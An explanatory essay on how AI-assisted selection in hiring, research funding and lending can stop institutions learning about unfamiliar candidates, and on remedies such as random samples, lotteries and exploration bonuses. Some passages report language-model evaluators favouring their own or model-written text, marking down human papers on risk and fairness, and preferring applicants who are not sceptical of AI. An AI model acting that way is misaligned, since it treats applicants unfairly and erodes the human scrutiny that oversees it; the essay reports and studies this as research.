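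Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or taking a vote that included smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. Xu and colleagues warn that the favoured style could otherwise become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring. An employer might then interview people from many backgrounds and still never learn about applicants who write differently.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which naming a model as the author shifted the evaluating models' preferences by up to 50%, regardless of who had written the text. Claude and Gemini both favoured text labelled as Claude's.

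The problem also affects research. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference with DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewer. Papers written by language models beat human papers on the same topic in 66% of comparisons and lost in 26%, even though the experimental results in the model-written papers were only predictions. Human judges didn't share this preference. The reviewer also gave persistently low scores to some human papers that discussed risks or fairness, although human judges considered those papers valuable.

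Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found a similar split over research questions. Language models rated machine-written questions as more novel than questions from published papers, while experts preferred the published questions and considered many of the machine-written ones narrow. The study's design partly explains the models' ratings, because it compared the best of five machine-written questions with a single published one.

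### Sorting start-ups

The clearest benefit of language models for exploration is that they let institutions look at more candidates in the same amount of time. Vismara and colleagues used one to sort 61,814 young companies for Freigeist Capital, a German investor that employs one of the researchers. They estimate that it worked 537 times faster than an analyst who spends two hours on each company. The model would get through the list in roughly 230 hours, compared with about 60 working years for the analyst.

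The model sorted companies into groups about as distinct as a human analyst's. The researchers deliberately didn't test whether its choices succeeded, because venture capital itself makes success more likely. The study supports using language models to widen the search, but it doesn't show that they can pick companies that will succeed. Vismara and colleagues also cite a start-up competition in which language models' assessments correlated at 0.52 with those of experienced investors. That is fairly close agreement, and the models may share some of the investors' mistakes.

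### When experts overrule advice

The harm from an adviser's errors depends on whether people follow its advice. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), using 19,545 real applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted admission from the university's earlier decisions. The models were about equally accurate but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

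If the officers had deferred to the scores, they would have admitted applicants more often when they saw the higher of the two models' scores. Seeing the higher score raised the probability of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The result held for applicants with high scores, and larger disagreements between the models had no consistent effect.

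This is encouraging evidence that experienced people can see a score without following it, but the experiment rules out only effects above about one percentage point. Since about 4.2% of the applicants whose scores differed got in, an effect of one point would still raise their chances by almost a quarter. For nearly half of those applicants, the two scores were only one step apart. The university presented the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off, so officers may defer more to an adviser that recommends a decision. Because the experiment compared one score with another, it can't show what would have happened without any score.

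Other studies that Lee and colleagues review show that expert judgement can help or harm. Staff on a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the computer displayed it incorrectly, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Judges in Kentucky overruled recommended bail decisions more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

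Whether people overrule advice to accept or advice to reject also affects what an institution learns. When a judge releases someone against the advice, the outcome can show whether the advice was wrong, but jailing someone against the advice prevents that outcome from being observed. Similarly, a funder learns more when staff fund proposals they were advised to reject than when they reject proposals they were advised to fund.

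### What happens as overruling declines

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals of an unfamiliar kind each year. Of these, 30% would succeed, but the adviser estimates 10% and so recommends rejecting them all. Staff overrule it on a few proposals, chosen more or less at random, and fund them. In the table, a year's results count as revealing the error if a true success rate of 10% would produce that many successes less than 5% of the time.

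| Share of advice overruled | Outcomes per year | Chance that a year's results expose the error | Years to collect 20 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 76% | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 35% | 2 |
| 5% | 5 | 16% | 4 |
| 2% | 2 | 9% | 10 |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | Never |

If staff overrule 20 of the adviser's 100 recommendations in the first year and the number halves every year, the funder will never collect more than 40 outcomes from overruled advice, 20 of them from the first year. Even if the adviser doesn't improve, staff may overrule it less because they are busy or because disagreeing takes more explaining than agreeing. Outsiders could take the decline as growing evidence that the adviser is reliable.

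Staff don't choose at random which of a model's rejections to overrule. If they approve only the rejected proposals that impress them most, a high success rate among those may reflect the staff's judgement rather than the quality of all the proposals the model rejected.

The number of people who can overrule a model may also fall. Hellmann and colleagues report that junior jobs in venture capital are especially vulnerable to AI, so the juniors who might have noticed an odd company low on the model's list may no longer be there. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that language models screening résumés tended to favour applicants who weren't sceptical of AI. The effect was limited when applicants differed in their qualifications, but an employer that screened this way could gradually end up with fewer people inclined to question a model's recommendations.

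### Who should make the decision

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model an organisation that can give authority over a decision to an AI or to a person. The AI's choices may be closer to what the organisation wants, but the person can make an effort to find out which option is best. The person has less reason to make that effort if the AI will decide anyway. When the effort is valuable, the organisation is more likely to give the person authority, and it may even prefer to invest less in making the AI reliable.

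A programme officer might spend a day reading a strange proposal if they could fund it, but not if the software's rejection were final. A more accurate adviser could therefore lead to worse decisions if it stopped people looking for what it had missed. Athey, Bryan and Gans focus on the effort that goes into a decision rather than on missing outcomes, but the two problems reinforce each other. An officer who no longer reads strange proposals won't fund any that the software rejected, so the funder won't find out how those would have done.

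Authority alone isn't enough, however. The person also needs time to investigate and must not be punished every time an unusual choice fails.

### Discoveries in mathematics

AI systems trained on existing text have recently proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Models trained on the past can therefore produce something new, so the belief that AI can only imitate is not a good reason to worry about lost exploration.

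A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but most selection decisions can't be checked this way. A system working on mathematics can therefore explore thousands of approaches, discard the failures and learn from them. If one idea in 1,000 works, a system that can check 5,000 ideas has a 99% chance of finding at least one that does, while a funder that can back only ten projects has a 1% chance and may wait ten years to find out.

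A system can therefore be excellent at generating ideas but poor at judging which projects to fund. A funder doesn't learn how the projects it rejects would have turned out with its support, and the success of those it funds depends partly on that support. Even in mathematics, a department that uses AI to decide whom to hire will wait years to learn whether it chose well.

Better simulations and automated laboratories could make more scientific ideas quick to test, as the antibiotic that a model found among existing molecules was. Future models may also predict the success of unfamiliar projects well enough that institutions need to explore less. But an institution could only know its model was that good by seeing how some unfamiliar projects turned out.

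### What an adviser could do better than a person

A good language model adviser could report its uncertainty, propose a trial and explain what the institution would learn from it. People can do this too, but few recruiters calculate the value of an interview before offering one, and a computer can do so in seconds.

Suppose an employer's usual applicants succeed 30% of the time. For a new kind of applicant, the adviser estimates a 40% chance that the success rate is 40% and a 60% chance that it is 20%. The expected rate is therefore 28%, so a greedy adviser would recommend the usual kind every time. A better adviser would recommend a trial of ten hires of the new kind, which would mean only 0.2 fewer successes on average. If at least four of the ten succeeded, the employer would continue with the new kind, and otherwise it would return to the usual kind. Over the next 200 hires, this plan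 would produce about 3.5 extra successes on average, even allowing for the chance that the trial leads to the wrong choice.

The adviser's starting probabilities could be wrong, and the tests of language models suggest that an employer would have to ask for this kind of analysis. The employer would also have to tell the adviser how the ten hires turned out, since the adviser has no other access to the results.

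## Detecting lost exploration and restoring it

An employer will plan a trial of unfamiliar applicants only if somebody suspects that the current model is missing good ones. The employer's usual reports won't raise that suspicion, because the hit rate can be satisfactory and the predictions can match the results even when the model overlooks good applicants. To find them, the employer needs comparisons or outcome data that it doesn't normally collect.

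### Outcomes an institution already has

Many institutions can start by comparing how their own staff make decisions. Suppose a company randomly assigns applications to two recruiters, who get 1,000 each. The strict one interviews 100 people, of whom 30 pass, and the lenient one interviews 150, of whom 42 pass. The 50 extra interviews produced 12 extra passes, a rate of 24%. If the company considers an interview worthwhile when the chance of a pass is at least 15%, the strict recruiter is turning away people worth seeing. The company can also split the extra interviews by kind of applicant. If 20 went to self-taught programmers and eight of them passed, while only four of the other 30 did, recruiters are probably underrating self-taught programmers.

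This comparison assumes that the lenient recruiter would also have interviewed everyone the strict one chose. It gives no information about applicants whom every recruiter rejects. It also needs more than one recruiter, so a company should run it before a single model takes over. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds two training methods on the same idea. One uses a single estimate of a model's error, and the other uses a range when the data don't determine a single value.

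Another approach gives extra weight to accepted candidates who resemble rejected ones, but this doesn't always help much. Kozodoi and colleagues tested it with data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had accepted in the normal way. When the researchers estimated a model's ranking accuracy from the normally accepted borrowers alone, they were off by about 12 percentage points without reweighting and about 13 with it.

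Their own method was off by only one point. It gives each rejected applicant a random outcome, based on the chance of default that an earlier scoring model assigned, and calculates the new model's accuracy. It repeats this many times and averages the results. This is a big improvement for a lender that wants to know how well its model works overall. It is much less useful for finding overlooked candidates, because the simulated outcomes come from the old scores. If the old model wrongly rated a kind of applicant as likely to default, most of their simulated outcomes will be defaults too.

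The records can also be misleading. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data from the American online lender LendingClub. In 2012, LendingClub issued 53,367 of the loans in the sample and rejected 337,277 applications, so 86% of the outcomes are missing. The files show the amount requested for rejected applicants, but for accepted applicants they can show a lower amount that the credit department approved. Someone matching the two groups could mistake this difference in bookkeeping for a difference between applicants.

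### Rejected candidates who succeed elsewhere

A studio could track what happens to the scripts it rejects, but it would need to count the flops as well as the hits. Suppose it rejects 500 scripts, other studios film 20 of them, and six become hits. Executives may remember the six as mistakes, but a hit rate of 30% could be no better than their own. The 20 are also an unusual group because other studios picked them, and nobody knows how the other 480 would have done.

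A rejected candidate's success elsewhere also depends on what the other institution did for them. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) shows that this problem remains even when rejected options are very easy to follow. It describes an automated cryptocurrency trading system that keeps recording the market after it declines a trade. The system might not have got the recorded prices if it had traded, because a purchase can itself move the price. The paper therefore treats the recorded prices and the prices the system would have got as separate quantities.

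### Similarity to past choices

An institution can measure how closely each year's choices resemble earlier ones without waiting for outcomes. A funder could compare the text of winning proposals with that of earlier winners, as Bonelli did with start-ups. It should make the same comparison for all submissions, since winners may become more alike only because the applications did.

A simpler measure is the share of selected proposals that belong to kinds with fewer than, say, 20 recorded outcomes. If that share falls from 12% to 2%, the funder is learning less than it used to. But the funder can't tell from this drop whether it is missing anything good, since the unfamiliar proposals may all have been weak.

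### Random samples

An institution has to choose some candidates it would normally reject in order to learn about them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does this every year, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) describe in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. Most of its audits target returns that look likely to understate the tax owed, but it also audits about 15,000 returns drawn at random from groups defined by income and tax credits. The IRS trains its main risk model only on these random audits, so the model doesn't learn from the results of its own selections.

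Henderson and colleagues used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing which returns to audit. Greedy selection did well at finding unpaid tax but gave badly biased estimates of the total unpaid tax across the population. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. The researchers also designed a method that favours risky returns but records each return's chance of an audit. A return with a 1% chance counts 100 times in the estimate, and one with a 50% chance counts twice. This weighting removes the bias, and the method finds about as much unpaid tax as the others, though its estimates vary more.

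Honest taxpayers bear much of the burden of random audits, because each audit checks a return almost line by line. The sample has been shrinking, and the IRS is under pressure to cut it further. However, federal rules require estimates of this kind, so the IRS has a legal reason to keep sampling, which a private employer doesn't.

A small random sample can easily miss rare successes. If 1% of rejected proposals would have led to breakthroughs, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A funder that suspects that its model underrates a certain kind of proposal will learn faster by sampling mostly from that kind.

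### Lending to people the lender had rejected

Some of the best evidence on randomised places comes from lenders, who can try out a rejected applicant cheaply and find out within months whether it was a mistake. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a South African company that made four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The experiment added three steps to the normal process:

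1. Loan officers sorted rejected applicants into hopeless and borderline cases.
2. For some borderline cases, a computer told the officer at random either to approve the loan or to reject it again.
3. The officer made the final decision.

The study covered 787 rejected applicants whom the lender considered potentially creditworthy, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. The extra loans appear to have been profitable, though much less so than the lender's normal loans. Six to twelve months later, applicants whom the computer had told officers to approve were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry, and they had higher incomes. They also reported more stress and depression.

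The managers were apparently right, but only about borderline applicants. The experiment left out hopeless applicants, and officers approved only 53% of the applicants they were told to approve, presumably the ones they liked best. A bank holding company absorbed the lender before it used the results.

A Nigerian lender explored more widely by automatically approving 4% of new applicants for about six months, whatever their credit score, unless they triggered a fraud alert (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*). After about three months, these applicants scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a measure of well-being, mostly because they were less depressed. The study found no large effect on income in either direction.

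This lender kept the stakes low by limiting first loans in the trial to between about $3 and $36, and borrowers who repaid could get larger ones. An employer could start with a short paid project, or a studio with a short film, and spend more only after a good result. This works best when the small first step tests the same thing as the full commitment. A short film may show that a director can work with actors, but not that audiences will pay to see a feature.

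Monedo's random loans turned out worse than the South African ones, since far more of the borrowers fell behind. That is still useful to know, because it suggests that the company's model was right about most of the people it rejected. If Monedo had given the same number of loans to normal borrowers, about 530 fewer would have gone bad. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 in a profit calculation, and at that size the extra losses would come to at most about $200,000 in unpaid principal.

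### Exploration bonuses in practice

An exploration bonus wastes fewer trials than assigning places at random. In hiring, Li and colleagues found that such a bonus widened the search but modestly lowered the estimated hiring rate.

An employer that adopts an exploration bonus should store the prediction and the bonus as separate numbers. It can then see which interviews it granted to learn more, cap their number each month, and check that the bonus shrinks as results arrive. If it merges the two numbers, managers may assume that a high score means a good applicant and lose trust in the system when several high scorers fail.

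The bonus also needs to be part of the scoring rule, because describing the uncertainty in a language model's prompt may not be enough to make it explore. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), prompts that explained the noise in the measurements led Claude Opus 4.7 to test fewer different candidates. The average fell from about 11 to as low as seven, and the model spent more of its tests on candidates it had already tried.

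### Lotteries for research grants

In the usual partial lottery, reviewers score every proposal, and the funder backs the best, rejects the worst and draws lots among the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Austrian Science Fund are among the funders that have adopted partial lotteries, according to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026).

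The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began using a lottery in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows check whether each application is good enough, and the academy draws the winners at random from the roughly 60% that pass. In the 2025–26 round, the academy reported 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. An applicant who passes the check therefore has roughly a one in three chance.

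A lottery should protect unusual proposals from small penalties, such as the drop of 4.5 percentile points for novelty in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment. In the academy's lottery, a proposal in the top 21.5% has the same chance as one in the top 17%. But a proposal that falls from the top 58% to the top 62.5% never enters the draw, so the lottery doesn't help work that reviewers strongly dislike.

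Results so far mostly concern who applies and who wins. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so most of the change came from who applied. People who expected an unfair panel may have been more willing to enter a draw, although the academy had no comparison group. The academy's chief executive says in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that rejected applicants have also been more accepting of the outcome.

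The academy hoped the trial would reduce the burden on assessors, but applications have risen by about 70%, which must have used up some of the time saved. It has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years were too few to see what research the grants produced.

A lottery also lets the funder measure what its grants achieve at little extra cost, because winners and losers of the draw differ only by luck. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for Explorer Grants, which fund potentially transformative ideas. A comparison of 88 researchers, followed for nearly four years on average, found no clear effect of winning on publications or citations. The uncertainty was large, with results compatible with anything from a third fewer publications to 39% more.

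None of this shows whether lotteries lead to better or more original research than ranking does. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, a guide from a coalition that works to reform research assessment, describes their effects as largely unknown. A funder could test this by randomly assigning some grant rounds to a lottery and others to ranking. But *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and Hind, 2023) concludes that such trials need large samples and would cost more than people expect.

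The main drawback of a lottery is that it discards what reviewers can tell about the proposals in the draw. This matters little among the best fifth, where Casadevall and colleagues found that panel scores hardly predicted citations. It could matter more in a draw that includes 60% of applications, because reviewers seem able to tell very good proposals from mediocre ones.

Thresholds also make the result depend on tiny differences. Using real reviews from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, Goldberg and colleagues found that changing one review by one point could alter a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points under existing designs. They propose a lottery in which the chance rises steadily with the score:

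chance of selection = *w* × score + *b*, but never below 0 or above 1

The funder chooses the slope *w* and then sets *b* so that the chances add up to the number of awards. In the paper's example, with four proposals and two awards, *w* is 2 and *b* is −0.6. A score of 0.4 gives a 20% chance, 0.7 gives 80%, and 0.8 or more guarantees an award. A gentler slope spreads the chances more evenly but selects more low-scoring work. In the example, proposals that score 0.3 or less have no chance, so the design makes the draw fairer near the boundaries but still excludes the proposals that reviewers liked least.

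### Reserved budgets and independent selectors

A funder can help those proposals by reserving money for unfamiliar work. It would define "unfamiliar" in advance, for example as using a method it has backed fewer than ten times, and let these proposals compete only with one another. Otherwise, reviewers will tend to give the money to the safest proposal that can be described as new. Applicants will learn to describe ordinary work as unfamiliar, so the definition should rest on the funder's own records as far as possible.

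There is little evidence on reserved budgets. The Explorer Grants combine a reserved budget with a lottery, so their results can't isolate the effect of the budget. Krieger and colleagues found that drug companies developed more novel drugs when they had more money, which suggests that protecting an organisation from the cost of failure can help. Li and colleagues tested a rigid interview quota and found that it performed poorly, which suggests that a reserved budget should run over a year or two, so that the institution can wait for strong unfamiliar candidates.

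Keeping several independent selectors takes less planning. A funder could record each reviewer's score before any discussion and let every reviewer choose one proposal to fund regardless of its average score. A company could use two models trained on different data and interview some applicants whom only one of them recommends. The institution should pool the outcomes so that one selector's discoveries can help the others.

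This adds work. Hedden and Raghavan point out another disadvantage, which is that discrimination can be harder to detect with several algorithms than with a single shared one, because the results depend on a complicated mixture of rankings instead of directly on one.

### When a trial pays for itself

Suppose a familiar kind of candidate succeeds 30% of the time. A new kind has a 25% chance of being better, with a success rate of 40%, and otherwise succeeds only 20% of the time. Its expected success rate is

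0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%

Each trial therefore costs 0.05 expected successes, and 20 trials cost one. The institution will switch to the new kind if at least seven of the 20 succeed. This happens 75% of the time if the new kind is better and 8.7% of the time if it is worse. Each later choice then gains or loses 0.1 successes, so the average gain per later choice is

0.25 × 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.75 × 0.087 × 0.1 ≈ 0.012

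The gains from the trial offset its losses after about 82 further choices. How long that takes depends on how often the institution chooses. The table is based on the assumptions that one choice in five goes to the new kind until the trial is complete, and that results arrive immediately.

| Who runs the trial | Choices per year | Trial complete after | Trial pays for itself after |
|---|---|---|---|
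| A recruiter | 200 | 6 months | 11 months |
| One film studio | 10 | 10 years | 18 years |
| Five studios that share results | 50 | 2 years | 3.6 years |

If the recruiter has to wait a year to see how the last hires do, the trial takes nearly two years to produce a net gain, which is still quick for a large employer. After 2,000 later hires, the employer would be about 23 successes ahead. For the studio, 18 years is far too long, because audiences' tastes would probably change before the trial was complete.

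A smaller trial helps only somewhat. If the studio tries five films and switches after three or more hits, it needs about 70 further films to make up for the trial's losses, or nine and a half years in all. A larger possible benefit helps much more. If the new kind of film would succeed 50% of the time in the good case, instead of 40%, the studio makes up for the losses of a five-film trial after only six further films, about three years from the start. A studio that makes few films should save its trials for ideas that could be much better than its usual work, while a recruiter can also test for modest improvements.

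The calculation also depends on the initial chance that the new kind is better. If that chance were 10% instead of 25%, the institution should switch only after nine or more successes in 20, and it would need about 510 further choices to make up for what it lost in the trial. Trying everything unfamiliar would be a waste for most institutions.

### The people who bear the cost

The institution keeps most of what it learns from a trial, but failures may harm the people who take part. A borrower who can't repay may have debts and a damaged credit record. In the Nigerian study, 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once, and the lender then barred them from further loans. Someone who leaves a secure job to become an exploratory hire could lose much more than the employer.

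Accepting an applicant in order to learn is easier to defend than rejecting a strong candidate for the same reason. The South African lender gave loans to people it would otherwise have turned away, whereas the IRS audits people who did nothing wrong. But when places are limited, every exploratory choice displaces somebody. If an employer with ten interviews gives one to an unfamiliar applicant, the person ranked tenth loses an interview and will probably never know. This seems a small injustice if the scores near the cut-off are mostly noise, and a larger one if they are accurate.

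Consent is another difficulty. The South African lender didn't tell applicants that chance played a part in its decisions. Telling them might have changed how they behaved, but an institution can disclose that it reserves some places for trials without saying who holds them. The British Academy does this openly, and applications went up.

A trial that is too small can also harm people outside it. If an employer hires three people from an unfamiliar background, gives them no support and sees all three struggle, managers may treat this as proof about everyone from that background. Even if the true success rate were 40%, all three would fail 22% of the time by chance.

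### Legal limits

An exploration bonus can depend on race or sex if these are among the model's inputs. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of either, and a 1991 amendment forbids them to adjust scores on employment-related tests by group. A larger bonus for Black applicants could break these rules even if the model adds it only because its data include few similar applicants. Li and colleagues note that allocating interview slots by race or gender often leads to legal challenges.

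Their model that ignored race, ethnicity and gender avoids the most obvious problem, which is using group membership to select applicants. It still selected a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters did. An employer could also base the bonus on unfamiliar degrees, jobs or skills, or hold a lottery among qualified applicants, which doesn't use group membership either.

The European Union's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027. One duty will require developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. The Act doesn't require anyone to explore, but a random sample of rejected applicants would be good evidence that a developer had looked for the problem.

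### Managers judged on this year's results

The people who run a trial may have the most to lose from it. The South African loan officers approved only about half of the loans the computer selected for approval, although management had told them to approve every one. Karlan and Zinman explain that the officers' pay gave them a reason to avoid risk. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's hit rate has the same reason to avoid a trial, even if it would pay for itself by next summer.

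Paying people to approve more candidates is not a good way to restore exploration. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied an experiment in which a bank began paying some loan officers according to how much they lent. These officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate rose by 24%, although the borrowers looked no different on paper. The new pay gave the officers no reason to learn which unfamiliar borrowers were good.

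In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso, who later worked on the streetlight study, showed that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for long-run success. Early success can be a sign that a manager played safe. In the example above, a manager who sticks with the familiar kind learns nothing but succeeds 30% of the time in the first period, compared with 25% for one who explores. A bonus for early success therefore favours the manager who doesn't explore.

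Manso also found that job security and quick feedback matter, since a manager who expects to be fired after a bad first year will never see the later reward. A company could leave a recruiter's exploratory hires out of the annual hit rate and pay the recruiter a bonus two years later if the trial has improved the company's choices. A studio executive may leave before the results arrive, so the studio would have to promise payment after the executive's departure or judge the executive on whether the trial was well designed.
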